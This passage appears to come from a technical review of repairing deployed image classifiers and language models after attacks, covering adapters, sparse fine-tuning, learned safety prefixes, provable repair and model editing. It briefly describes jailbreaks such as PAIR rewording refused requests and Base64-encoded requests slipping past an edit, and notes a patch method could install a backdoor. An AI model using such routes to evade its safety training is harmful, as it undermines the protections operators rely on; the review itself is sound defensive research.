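More seriously, the table almost certainly measures resistance only to attacks that were not recomputed for the patched model. The paper's formulas use the unpatched weights to compute the training attacks, and the paper describes no step that recomputes the test attacks on the patched weights. Neddo and colleagues prepared one sticker for each part of the data set and reused it throughout that part. A score of 98% under AutoAttack would also be very surprising if the attack had targeted the patched model, since the best CIFAR-10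 network reaches about 74% at the same ε.

### Combining adapters

An owner whose model has faced five attacks will want to apply all five patches at once. Neddo and colleagues first combined separately trained adapters by adding a weighted average of their corrections to the original weights. This mostly worked for pairs. Combining the circular-sticker and PGD adapters, for example, gave about 98% accuracy against stickers and against PGD. With three adapters, the result depended on which ones were combined. The model kept 99.04% accuracy on unaltered pictures with the two sticker adapters and the PGD adapter, but fell to 92.10% with the FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack adapters.

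With all five adapters combined, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 97.74% to 59.30%, and it scored between 52% and 60% under every attack, far worse than with no patch. Swin's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 45.70%. Neddo and colleagues attribute this to interference between the adapters. Each had learned to correct the original model, but in combination each was correcting a model that the other four had already changed.

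They then trained the five adapters one at a time, starting with the original model and freezing each adapter in place before training the next. The finished vision transformer scored 99.42% on unaltered pictures and at least 98.37% under every attack. Reversing the order changed no score by more than 0.2 points. The doubt about fixed attacks applies here too, but it can't explain the large contrast with 59.30%, since unaltered pictures involve no attack.

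Training adapters in sequence suits an owner who faces new attacks one at a time, but it makes patches harder to withdraw. The third adapter, for example, is trained to correct a model that already contains the first two. If the first causes problems, removing it leaves the later ones on a model they were never trained for, and Neddo and colleagues did not test this case. The owner can be sure of the result only when removing the latest adapter. Customers also need to trust whoever supplies a patch because, as the paper acknowledges, the same method could install a backdoor.

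### Training only the weights that matter most

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, argue that LoRA reduces the number of trained weights in the wrong way. They think resistance to attack depends on a small number of the original weights, scattered through the network, which a low-rank correction can't adjust individually. Their method, SAFT, finds these weights and trains them directly.

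SAFT begins with one epoch of adversarial training, during which it records how strongly the loss under attack depends on each weight. The score for weight i is

sᵢ = average over the pictures of | ∂L(θ, x + δ, y) / ∂θᵢ |

where δ is the change made by the attack. The owner selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores, searching only the main matrices if the network is a transformer. Adversarial training then continues with the update

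θ ← θ − η ( m ⊙ ∇L )

where η is the learning rate and m is a list with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other. Multiplying by m cancels the update for all the weights outside the selection. On ViT-B, a vision transformer of the same type and size as the one in the traffic-sign tests, the selection came to 3.1 million of 85.2 million weights.

Wang and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that these weights matter more than others. The top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting them to zero in a fully trained robust network cut its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the network needs the selected weights for more than resisting attacks. But training a random 5% of the weights gave only 11.92%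 accuracy under PGD, and training the 5% that mattered most for ordinary pictures gave 25.36%, compared with 44.41% for SAFT. Selections made with PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack overlapped by more than 80%, so the choice of attack made little difference.

The next table compares SAFT with full adversarial training and rank-32 LoRA on ViT-B, at ε = 8/255. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Wang and colleagues extrapolated the hours for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 from the time per training step.

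| Method | Weights trained | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | Hours | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 96.26% | 0.00% | 80.94% | 0.00% | – | – |
| Full training | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 58.82% | 14.92% | 4.9 | 6.55 GiB |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 55.53% | 4.89% | 7.1 | 6.13 GiB |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 54.40% | 14.34% | 4.8 | 5.58 GiB |

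SAFT was about as robust as full training on both data sets, though less accurate on ordinary pictures. On two other transformers, it finished two to three points behind full training under AutoAttack. With only 1% of the weights selected, it still scored 40.82% on CIFAR-10. These results suggest that lasting resistance does not require changing every weight. However, which weights are changed matters, since the wrong 5% gave very little protection.

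LoRA did worse than SAFT under attack in every comparison and almost failed on TinyImageNet. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the low-rank constraint, but their test may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. They describe one learning rate and one schedule for all the methods and report no separate tuning for the adapters, which often need a different learning rate. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 40.29% on CIFAR-10, which closed more than half the gap between LoRA and SAFT.

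The training times are the most useful result for an owner with little computing power. LoRA trained about a twentieth as many weights as full training but took 7.1 hours, compared with 4.9 for full training. Computing attacks takes most of that time. Each attack step must run the calculation back through every layer, even those with frozen weights, and the adapters add multiplications to every pass. SAFT saves no time either, because it computes a gradient for every weight and then discards most of the gradients.

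Training fewer weights saves memory, because the training program keeps extra numbers for each weight it updates. SAFT needed about 1 GiB less than full training here. Wang and colleagues calculate a saving of 4.5 GiB for a transformer with 632 million weights trained with Adam, a common method that stores two extra numbers for each weight. That could be enough to make a repair fit on the owner's graphics card. Neddo and colleagues could train faster mainly because they computed their attacks once, in advance, which can be done with or without adapters.

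### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

Patched models score 98% under AutoAttack in Neddo and colleagues' traffic-sign tests and 42% in Wang and colleagues' tests. This gap doesn't show that adapters work far better on traffic signs, because the models' scores already differed widely before repair. With the same type of network and the same ε of 8/255, the unrepaired model's accuracy is 73.65% in Neddo and colleagues' tests and 0% in Wang and colleagues'.

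The differences between the pictures don't explain this. The traffic signs measured 224 by 224 pixels and the CIFAR-10 pictures 32 by 32, and larger pictures give an attacker more pixels to change. An ordinary network usually scores zero at this strength, so something probably weakened the attack on the traffic-sign classifier, such as a mismatch between the pixel scale the attack used and the one the model expected. The paper doesn't mention the problem. Its results still allow comparisons between adapters that faced the same altered pictures, but the delivery firm can't use them to estimate how much protection to expect against a properly run attack.

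### Training with a few hundred examples

Both papers also used tens of thousands of training pictures, while the delivery firm has a few hundred. Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, used a number closer to the firm's. He trained LoRA adapters on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, using four labelled pictures per class. That makes 404 pictures for UCF101, a collection covering 101 kinds of human action.

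Training an adapter against full-strength PGD from the start failed on two of the four data sets. On UCF101 it left a classifier that was right 1.14% of the time, little better than guessing. DAC-LoRA avoids this by starting with weak attacks and strengthening them during training. It measures how much room an attack has left with the score

c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one and g the gradient of the loss at x′. The first term adds up the absolute values of the gradient and multiplies by ε. It estimates how much the loss could rise if every pixel moved as far as allowed in the worst direction. The second term estimates how much of that rise the attack has already achieved. A score near zero means that the attack has almost nothing left to gain. PGD stops once the score falls below a threshold, and the threshold drops steadily to zero, so later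 attacks have to take more steps.

The table shows the accuracy of one version of CLIP on unaltered pictures and under a 20-step PGD attack, with either an ordinary adapter, an adapter trained on fixed-strength PGD, or DAC-LoRA.

| Data set | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: fixed-strength | Unaltered: DAC-LoRA | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: fixed-strength | Attacked: DAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
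| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.16% | 82.60% | 94.20% | 29.19% | 61.01% | 72.86% |
| DTD (textures) | 63.73% | 37.59% | 55.20% | 6.68% | 19.50% | 31.44% |
| Oxford Pets | 80.99% | 4.80% | 81.98% | 10.08% | 3.24% | 44.45% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 80.44% | 1.14% | 71.85% | 4.00% | 1.14% | 37.75% |

The improvement is large, but the paper gives two different strengths for the test attack. The experiment description sets ε at 8/255, while a later table lists the same DAC-LoRA scores under 2/255 and gives lower ones for 8/255, including 26.38% on UCF101 and 27.45% on Oxford Pets. The main results probably used 2/255, since an ordinary adapter would be unlikely to reach 29% on Caltech101 under a proper attack at 8/255.

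Using 16 pictures per class instead of four raised accuracy by seven to ten points at 2/255. At 8/255, the extra pictures made no difference on two data sets and lowered accuracy by several points on the other two. Every run had 500 updates, which may have been too few. Umrajkar tested only with PGD and presents the work as a proof of concept. The results show that about 400 pictures can give a model some resistance to small changes, provided its pretraining was as broad as CLIP's.

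Text models must also cope with accidental changes, such as typing errors. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) trained adapters on a few hundred to a thousand sentences and tested them on misspelt and altered text rather than against an attacker. One of their data sets, Banking77, contains customers' questions to a bank, sorted into 77 kinds, much like the messages a customer assistant receives.

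Their basic method applies a single FGSM step to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words. It moves each number by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the adapter on the result. With 1,000 training examples from Banking77, this raised a LoRA adapter's accuracy on clean text from 66.42% to 72.86%. With half as many examples, accuracy rose from 36.29% to 43.30%, and with the full training set it hardly changed. Each batch took 1.4 times as long as in ordinary LoRA training.

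Misspellings need a different treatment because language models read text in pieces called tokens. "Card" is one token, but "crd" becomes two unfamiliar ones whose embeddings lie far from the original. Cohen and colleagues also tried a version that makes one kind of single-character change at each position in a sentence and uses the gradient to pick the most harmful result. With 1,000 training examples, accuracy on a test of relations between words rose from 60.67% to 65.14% for inputs with one letter deleted.

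Cohen and colleagues also found that their method helped adapters far more than full fine-tuning. On a small part of Banking77, it raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA and 0.9 with full fine-tuning. They suggest that training fewer weights reduces overfitting to the altered examples. But for this comparison they report only the gains, not the starting accuracies, so full fine-tuning may have had less room to improve. LoRA gained 23.6 points even on clean text, which suggests that the adapter trained without their method had learned the task poorly.

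### A learned prefix for language models

Arif and colleagues use a patch even smaller than a LoRA patch. A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding before its first layer. Their patch places 50 extra embeddings before those of the prompt. These "virtual tokens" need not correspond to any words, so training can adjust them freely. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch has 204,800, equal to about 0.003% of the model's weight count. The patch slowed the model by 2.5%.

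The method needs a safer model for the patched one to imitate. In the first training stage, the safer model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix P to make those answers more probable:

L(P) = −Σ log p( y | [P; x] )

Here x is the prompt, y is the safer model's answer and [P; x] is the prefix followed by the prompt. The prefix starts as the embeddings of a written instruction to give safe responses. Starting from random numbers worked much worse against toxic language, such as insults and threats.

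The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method of training on pairs of answers. The preferred answer y₊ comes from the safer model and the rejected answer y₋ from the unpatched one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( β [ log( p_P(y₊) / p(y₊) ) − log( p_P(y₋) / p(y₋) ) ] )

where p is the probability the unpatched model gives to an answer and p_P is the probability with the prefix in place. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Arif and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the comparison. The loss falls as the prefix makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before. To keep the lesson clear, they used only pairs in which the preferred answer was acceptable and clearly safer than the other. Both stages were necessary: the first alone left toxicity close to its original level, and the second alone made the text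 much less fluent.

Training used 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of processor time. Arif and colleagues tested the toxicity patch on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, generating 25 continuations for each. Without the patch, Llama-2-7B produced at least one toxic continuation for 99.2% of the prompts. A written instruction to be safe reduced this to 83.1%, and the patch reduced it to 12.5%. The rate for the safer model used as the teacher was 46.7%. The patched model probably did better than its teacher because training used the least toxic of the teacher's answers to each prompt. The patch was less effective on Llama-3-8B, which still produced at least one toxic continuation for 45.8% of the prompts.

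In the same tests, a rank-16 LoRA adapter with 40 million weights reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than a point for the two Llama models but fell by more than five points for Aya-23, a multilingual model.

To test their patch on harmful requests, Arif and colleagues started from three models they had made too compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions. Patching reduced the attack success rate on 320 requests from about 70% to zero on all three. They also tried jailbreaks, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording a refused request. The jailbreaks always succeeded on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones, but PAIR had only five attempts at each request, which is few for an attack that works by trial and error.

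They did not measure how often the patched models refused harmless requests, which the company with the customer assistant would also need to know. One of their examples from the gender bias test gives some reason to worry. The patched model avoided gendered words, but it also stopped responding to the prompt. It continued two sentences, one about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting, with almost the same stock description of a sociable person who enjoys travel.

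The safer model only has to supply text for training the patch, so it need not be a version of the faulty model. Arif and colleagues trained patches for Llama-2 on answers from Aya-23 and Llama-3, and both worked better than patches trained on answers from a safer version of Llama-2. The stated training time excludes the computing time needed to produce the safer model, which they put at 96 processor-hours for the safer Llama-2. If no available model handles the new jailbreak well, the patch has no suitable answers to imitate. The owner also needs enough access to the faulty model to compute gradients and insert embeddings, which a company that rents a model through a text interface usually lacks.

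Prefixes combined even less well than adapters. Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxicity and one against gender bias on Llama-2-7B. The toxicity patch alone left 43% of prompts with a toxic continuation, compared with 12.5% in their earlier test, and they do not explain the difference. Averaging the two patches brought the figure back to 100%. Freezing the toxicity patch and training a second alongside it gave 83%, even though half the examples in the second round were for toxicity. Retraining a single patch on the same mixture gave 58%. When they added a third problem, harmful requests, the figure rose to at least 85% with every method.

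Adapters trained in sequence probably did better on traffic signs because the model had the same task under all five attacks, naming the sign correctly. Avoiding insults, avoiding gendered words and refusing dangerous requests are different behaviours, and 50 virtual tokens may be too few for all three. Training one prefix on all the problems at once might work better, but Arif and colleagues report no such test.

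## Editing only the faulty behaviour

Training adapters or learned prefixes lowers an average loss, which doesn't guarantee that every known failure is fixed or that answers that were already right stay right. Fine-tuning the original weights on a few failures has the same problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned SqueezeNet on 752 photographs until it classified all of them correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. When they changed only one layer and stopped early, accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't fall, but the network classified at most 28% of the failures correctly in any test, compared with about 18% before fine-tuning.

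Supporters of targeted edits prefer calculating a repair to training one. The owner lists the failures and the correct output for each. If a program finds a change to the model that produces those outputs, the listed failures are guaranteed to be fixed. Keeping the change small should also protect the model's other behaviour, but it does not always do so.

### Turning a repair into a linear program

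Most of these methods were designed for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each weight feeding the unit therefore affects both whether the unit is on and how large its output is. This makes exact repair very hard, because changing one weight can switch units on or off and so alter the effect of every other change. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method had repaired only three inputs after several days on a network with 13,350 weights.

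The Provable Repair method uses two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for a given input. The second computes the answer. Each of its units passes on its total input, even if negative, when the matching unit in the first copy is on, and outputs zero otherwise. Before any edit, the pair gives exactly the same answers as the original network.

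The owner then changes the weights of one layer in the second copy. This can't switch any unit on or off, so the output for an input x changes in proportion to the edit:

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ

Here N(x) is the original list of class scores, Δ is the list of changes to the layer's weights, and Jₓ contains the rate at which each score rises with each weight. The formula is exact in the split network for changes of any size within one layer, whereas in an ordinary network it is accurate only for very small changes.

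A failing picture gets the right label if the score of its true class is higher than every other score. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them all is a linear program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves quickly. "Smallest" can mean the lowest sum of the absolute changes or the lowest maximum change. If no Δ satisfies them all, the software proves this, and the owner can try another layer.

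### A worked example with two units

Suppose the final layer computes a score from two hidden units. For a failing input they output 1 and 2, and the score must rise by 2. If the owner changes the two weights by δ₁ and δ₂, the requirement is

δ₁ + 2δ₂ = 2

Keeping the larger change as small as possible gives δ₁ = δ₂ = 2/3. The repair also affects another input, which the network already classifies correctly. The units output 2 and 0 for this input, so its score rises by 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. This side effect is harmless if the input was far from the boundary between two classes, but it can change the label if the input was close.

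Measuring the size of the edit differently moves the side effect to other inputs. Minimising the sum of absolute changes gives δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1, which leaves the output for the second input unchanged. But the output for an input with activations 0 and 3 rises by 3, whereas the equal changes would raise it by 2.

The owner can also protect particular inputs by adding constraints. If the input with activations 2 and 0 must keep its score, δ₁ must be zero, but a repair is still possible. If an input with activations 0 and 1 must keep its score too, δ₂ must also be zero and no repair is possible. Real layers have many more weights to adjust, but constraints can still rule out every repair. With all 752 photographs on the list, the software proved that two of the ten SqueezeNet layers it tried could not be repaired.

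### Repairing a whole region

Point repair covers only the inputs on the list, while region repair covers every input in a continuous range. Region repair works because a ReLU network divides its possible inputs into linear regions. Within each region the same units are on, so the output is a linear function of the input. A linear function on a shape with flat sides takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, so if the corners satisfy the requirement, everything between them does too.

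In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, a network with a single input must output a value between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Two linear regions meet at 1, so checking the network at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough, and changing one weight by 0.2 repairs the whole range. The edit does not move the boundary at 1, because the first copy of the network still determines which units are on.

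Sotoudeh and Thakur applied region repair to handwritten digits in fog. A straight line from a clear picture to its foggy version contains every intermediate amount of fog, and 100 such lines produced 16,024 corner points to check. The same approach does not work for the usual adversarial threat model, in which each pixel can change by up to ε. For a digit with 784 pixels, the allowed pictures form a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, even before the network's own regions divide it further. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired only lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

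### Drawdown in practice

The SqueezeNet test used a version of the network cut down to nine classes and unaltered photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Both methods corrected the classification of every photograph on the list. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on about 500 ordinary photographs. The ranges for fine-tuning come from two batch sizes.

| Photographs to correct | Provable Repair: drawdown | Provable Repair: minutes | Fine-tuning: drawdown | Fine-tuning: minutes |
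|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 8.2–10.2 | 4.5–9.4 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12–27 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 11.1–13.8 | 34–69 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 13.4–15.4 | 82–153 |

The figures for Provable Repair come from the layer whose repair gave the lowest drawdown. An owner wouldn't know in advance which layer that was, and repairing early layers sometimes did far more damage. Repairing all the layers in turn took 15 minutes for 100 photographs and more than four hours for 752, longer than fine-tuning.

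Fine-tuning also did well on the foggy digits once it had a suitable learning rate. Provable Repair of the last layer raised accuracy on new foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% but lowered it on clear ones by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on foggy digits by 60 points, lowered it on clear ones by 3.2 and took less than two seconds. With a learning rate five times as high, though, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by between 31 and 56 points in three runs and ruined the network in a fourth. An owner with enough ordinary pictures to compare settings may therefore do better with fine-tuning, unless Provable Repair's guarantee for every amount of fog is worth the larger loss of accuracy on clear digits.

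Provable Repair had its best result on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision. The network takes only five numbers as input, and its designers can write down rules it must never break. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it to follow one such rule on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space, which took 21 seconds. The repaired network gave the right advice in 5,176 of 5,466 other cases where it had broken the rule. It also still gave the right advice in all 5,466 test cases it had got right before the repair, whereas fine-tuning led to wrong advice in 650 of them.

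### Searching for better weights

Other methods first look for the few weights most responsible for a failure. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, which considers only the weights feeding the final layer. It measures how strongly the loss depends on each weight and how much that weight contributes to the output. It then keeps each weight that no other weight beats on both measures. In tests with five failing inputs, this left about five weights on average.

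Arachne adjusts the selected weights by particle swarm optimisation. It tests a hundred candidate settings at once and repeatedly moves each towards both its own best setting so far and the best found by any candidate. A setting scores well if it corrects the failures and keeps 200 correctly classified inputs correct. The owner therefore needs little data. With a single failing input, the search found a repair in 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the data set. It found none when Sohn and colleagues selected the weights at random.

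They also gave Arachne five pictures of cats that a deliberately under-trained CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled as dogs. The repair reduced this mistake by 21.3% on test pictures, largely by making the classifier more likely to answer "cat", so it also mislabelled some dogs as cats. Retraining on the same five pictures often corrected more of the failures, but it usually caused an error on at least one of the 200 inputs that the repair was supposed to protect.

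Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, used a constraint solver in place of the search. For each class, they took five failing and five correctly classified pictures and selected five weights feeding that class's output. The solver then looked for changes to these weights that made the network label all ten pictures correctly. With more pictures or weights, there was often no solution. They then combined the corrections for all the classes, so the guarantee for each set of ten pictures may not hold for the finished network.

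NNrepair can also edit an earlier layer, which has no correct label to aim for. Usman and colleagues used the training data to find which units in that layer are usually on or off for correctly classified members of each class. They then required the failing pictures to match this pattern. On average, each pattern they used covered more than a thousand training pictures, so this version is of little use to an owner who has only a few hundred.

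On handwritten digits attacked with FGSM, NNrepair's last-layer repair raised accuracy from 28.37% to 38.77%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 3.14 points. On a CIFAR-10 network with 890,000 weights, neither kind of repair raised accuracy by more than 0.34 points. These results are poor even for fixed attacks, and suggest that correcting a few examples per class does little about the general weakness.

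### Adding a patch to one region

Changing very few weights doesn't necessarily keep a repair local. Fu and Li (2021) point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that even one weight can affect the output for every input. They also found a flaw in the split network that Provable Repair uses. Its output can jump as the input changes, because a unit in the second copy may be passing on a large value when its partner switches off.

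The repair method REASSURE leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that acts almost only within the linear region containing the failing input. In one example, a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should never output more than 2, but it outputs 2.6 for the input (0.9, 0.9). Throughout that input's linear region, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. A linear program finds the smallest sufficient correction, p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂. Adding it lowers the output from 2.6 to 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9) and from 3 to 2 at (1, 1), where the output was highest.

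A second component, g(x), confines the correction to the region. It equals 1 inside and falls quickly to 0 outside. With σ standing for the ReLU function, the repaired network is

f(x) + σ( p(x) + g(x) − 1 ) − σ( −p(x) + g(x) − 1 )

Inside the region, where g is 1, the last two terms add up to p(x). Farther away, where g is 0, both terms are zero because the absolute value of p never exceeds 1, so the original output is unchanged. The owner can build such a patch with only one failing input and a statement of what its output should be.

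REASSURE corrects every input in the region, but the region may be too small for the repair to be useful. A large network has an enormous number of regions, so if an attacker changes a picture slightly differently, it will usually fall in another one. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repaired small digit classifiers with REASSURE. Whenever it finished, it corrected all the listed attacks with no drawdown, but it corrected between 0.3% and 51% of other attacks on the same pictures, depending on the network and the size of the attack.

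Correcting a model within a region can make it perform worse there. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE significantly worsened the performance of control networks in the regions it repaired.

In PRUNE, Li and colleagues use these patches for the opposite purpose, to make a model forget someone's data. They add a patch that gives that data point a wrong label, and they prove that this can leave the predictions for all other training points unchanged. They attach the patch only to the final, fully connected layers, so the earlier layers can be of any kind. A repair could also patch only those final layers, but the patch would then act on a region of extracted features that quite different pictures might share.

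### Proving robustness around given pictures

Chi and colleagues designed PatchPro so that a repair would cover every small alteration of a picture, as the usual threat model requires. For each listed picture, it defines a box containing every version in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. Each box has its own patch, a small network that switches on when an input falls inside the box and adds its outputs to the original class scores.

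PatchPro trains the patches with DeepPoly, a verification tool. For each wrong class, DeepPoly calculates an upper limit on how far that class's score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the box. Training adjusts the patch to bring these limits below zero. Once they are all below zero, no picture in the box can get a wrong label. If training stalls, the program splits the box in two and works on each half.

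The limits become too loose in deep networks, so Chi and colleagues attached the patches near the end of these networks and estimated the range of features in each box from a sample of attacked pictures. The sample can miss some features, so there is no proof that these repairs work.

They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with 50 to 1,000 attacked pictures, a realistic amount for an owner with limited data. The table shows results for ResNet18 with 200 pictures and ε = 8/255. CARE uses particle swarm optimisation, APRNN is a successor to Provable Repair that doesn't need the split network, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training. Only AutoAttack targeted the repaired network.

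| Method | Listed attacks corrected | Other attacks on the same pictures corrected | Listed pictures, AutoAttack | Test pictures, AutoAttack | Drawdown in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Provable Repair | 100% | 54.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.2 |
| APRNN | 100% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.6 |
| TRADES | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 15.9 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 0.0 |

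Provable Repair corrected every attack on the list, as it guarantees, but gave no protection once AutoAttack could search for new alterations, even of the same 200 pictures. It is not clear that adding more pictures to the list would help, and doing so can increase the drawdown. On VGG19, another CIFAR-10 network, the drawdown was about 20 points with 50 pictures, 40 with 100 and 50 with 200.

PatchPro's 88.3% accuracy on attacked test pictures would beat the record of about 74% by a wide margin, but it is also exactly the network's accuracy on unattacked pictures. AutoAttack appeared to have no effect because of how the patches were chosen. When a picture lies outside every box, PatchPro uses the patches for the class that the original network assigns to it. Chi and colleagues chose the patches from the clean picture and kept them while the attack altered it, so the attacked picture came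 with patches that already favoured the right answer.

A deployed classifier receives only the altered picture. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate detector to recognise attacked inputs and recover their labels, but the protection can then be no better than the detector. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of patch. With a single patch for all 200 pictures, the network corrected only 12% of the listed attacks, and 5.4% of test pictures withstood AutoAttack.

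The 100% figure for listed pictures does not have this problem, because PatchPro can check whether an input lies close to a picture it has stored. But the owner could get the same protection by storing each picture's correct label and returning it whenever an input is close enough to that picture. For the delivery firm, this would protect a few hundred old photographs of signs, but an attacker would be altering what the cameras see today.

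### Choosing neurons by their contribution

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, SHARPEN, which tries to find the source of a fault more precisely before searching for a repair. SHARPEN ranks neurons by their Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is one member's share of a team's winnings, based on how much that member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. SHARPEN treats neurons as the members and the score for a chosen label as the winnings. Exact values would take far too long to compute, so it approximates them with only one backward pass.

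SHARPEN ranks the layers by how abnormal their contributions are on faulty inputs, then ranks the neurons within the worst layers. To adjust the selected neurons, it draws a batch of random changes, tests them, and draws the next batch from a distribution shifted towards the best ones. Changes score higher if they remove the fault, keep accuracy on ordinary inputs and are small. This search needs no gradients, so it also works on networks without ReLU units.

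On a ResNet18 that recognises German traffic signs, SHARPEN reduced the success rate of FGSM attacks by 99.8% and accuracy by only 0.37%. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced attack success by 95% and accuracy by 0.66%. Choosing the right neurons was essential, since changing random neurons in the CIFAR-10 network reduced attack success by less than 1%.

However, Sun and colleagues made the test easier in two ways. They used fixed attacks, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network gave one particular label, such as "speed limit 20 km/h" for the signs. The repair would therefore count as a success even if the network mistook an attacked stop sign for a different speed limit. Sun and colleagues do not report how many attacked signs the repaired network read correctly, which the delivery firm would need to know.

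### How large a network each method has handled

The next table lists what the owner must supply and the largest networks in the tests described here. The entry for REASSURE comes from Chi and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | What the owner must supply | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Provable Repair | Failing inputs and their correct labels | VGG19, with up to 200 pictures |
| Arachne | One to five failures and 200 correctly classified inputs | VGG16 with extra layers |
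| NNrepair | Five failing and five correct inputs per class for a last-layer repair | 890,000 weights |
| REASSURE | Failing inputs and the required outputs | Small digit classifiers |
| PatchPro | 50 to 1,000 attacked pictures and their originals | WRN101-2, a wide residual network, without a proof |
| SHARPEN | Faulty and ordinary inputs | ResNet18 for attacks, VGG16 for backdoors |

Provable Repair ran out of time or memory when Chi and colleagues gave it 500 CIFAR-10 images. REASSURE also ran out with 500 images on two of the three digit classifiers. The largest networks in the table have fewer than 150 million weights, less than a fortieth as many as Llama-2-7B. Sun and colleagues leave language models to future work because calculating Shapley values for them would take too much computation.

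### Editing a language model

A single large matrix in Llama-2-7B has about 45 million weights, so a linear program for one layer would have 45 million unknowns. To edit language models, researchers instead use locate-then-edit methods, which need less computation and were first developed to correct facts. ROME, published in 2022, is the best-known example.

To locate a fact, ROME disturbs the model's activations until the model no longer gives the usual answer, then restores them one place at a time to find which restorations bring the answer back. These are mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME edits a matrix W in one of these layers. W multiplies a list of numbers k, called the key, which represents the subject. The result, Wk, is called the value and carries information about the subject.

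The edit must make the matrix return a new value v for the key k, while changing its output for other keys as little as possible. The solution is a single formula:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to limit changes to their outputs. The edit still shifts the output for any key that overlaps with k to some extent, as in the two-unit example. If C is ignored, the formula changes the two weights in that example by 0.4 and 0.8, which raises the score of the input with activations 2 and 0 by 0.8. Damage can build up over many successive edits.

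To remove unsafe behaviour, the editor chooses a key that represents a harmful request and a value that leads to a refusal. *DELMAN* (2025) builds the key from the words that make a request harmful. Because the same words can appear in harmless requests, it also penalises changes in the model's answers to those. For example, a user who asks how to kill a frozen program should still get an answer. In its tests, jailbreaks succeeded less often on the edited models, which largely kept their general abilities.

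Such an edit suits the company with the customer assistant better than the methods for image classifiers do, if the company has access to the weights. The edit needs only a few examples and no full retraining. But the formula guarantees only a new value for one key in one layer, not a refusal. The same request in Base64 contains none of the original words, so the edit will work on it only if the model produces a similar key in the edited layer while decoding the text.

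## Cleaning the input and leaving the model unchanged

A program that cleans each input needs no access to the model's internals, unlike adapters, prefixes and edits, so it also works with a rented model. It also suits an owner who has the weights but does not want to alter a model that has already passed its tests.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes two likely users. A supplier may want to offer a robust version of its image classifier without maintaining and validating a second model, and a customer may want protection that the supplier doesn't offer. One cleaner can serve many classifiers because it changes the images, not the classifiers' weights. It can also be trained without any attacks, because it only has to learn what ordinary images look like. But the owner must clean every input, attacked or not, for as long as the model is in use, which can eventually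 take more compute than retraining.

### Compression, rounding and cropping

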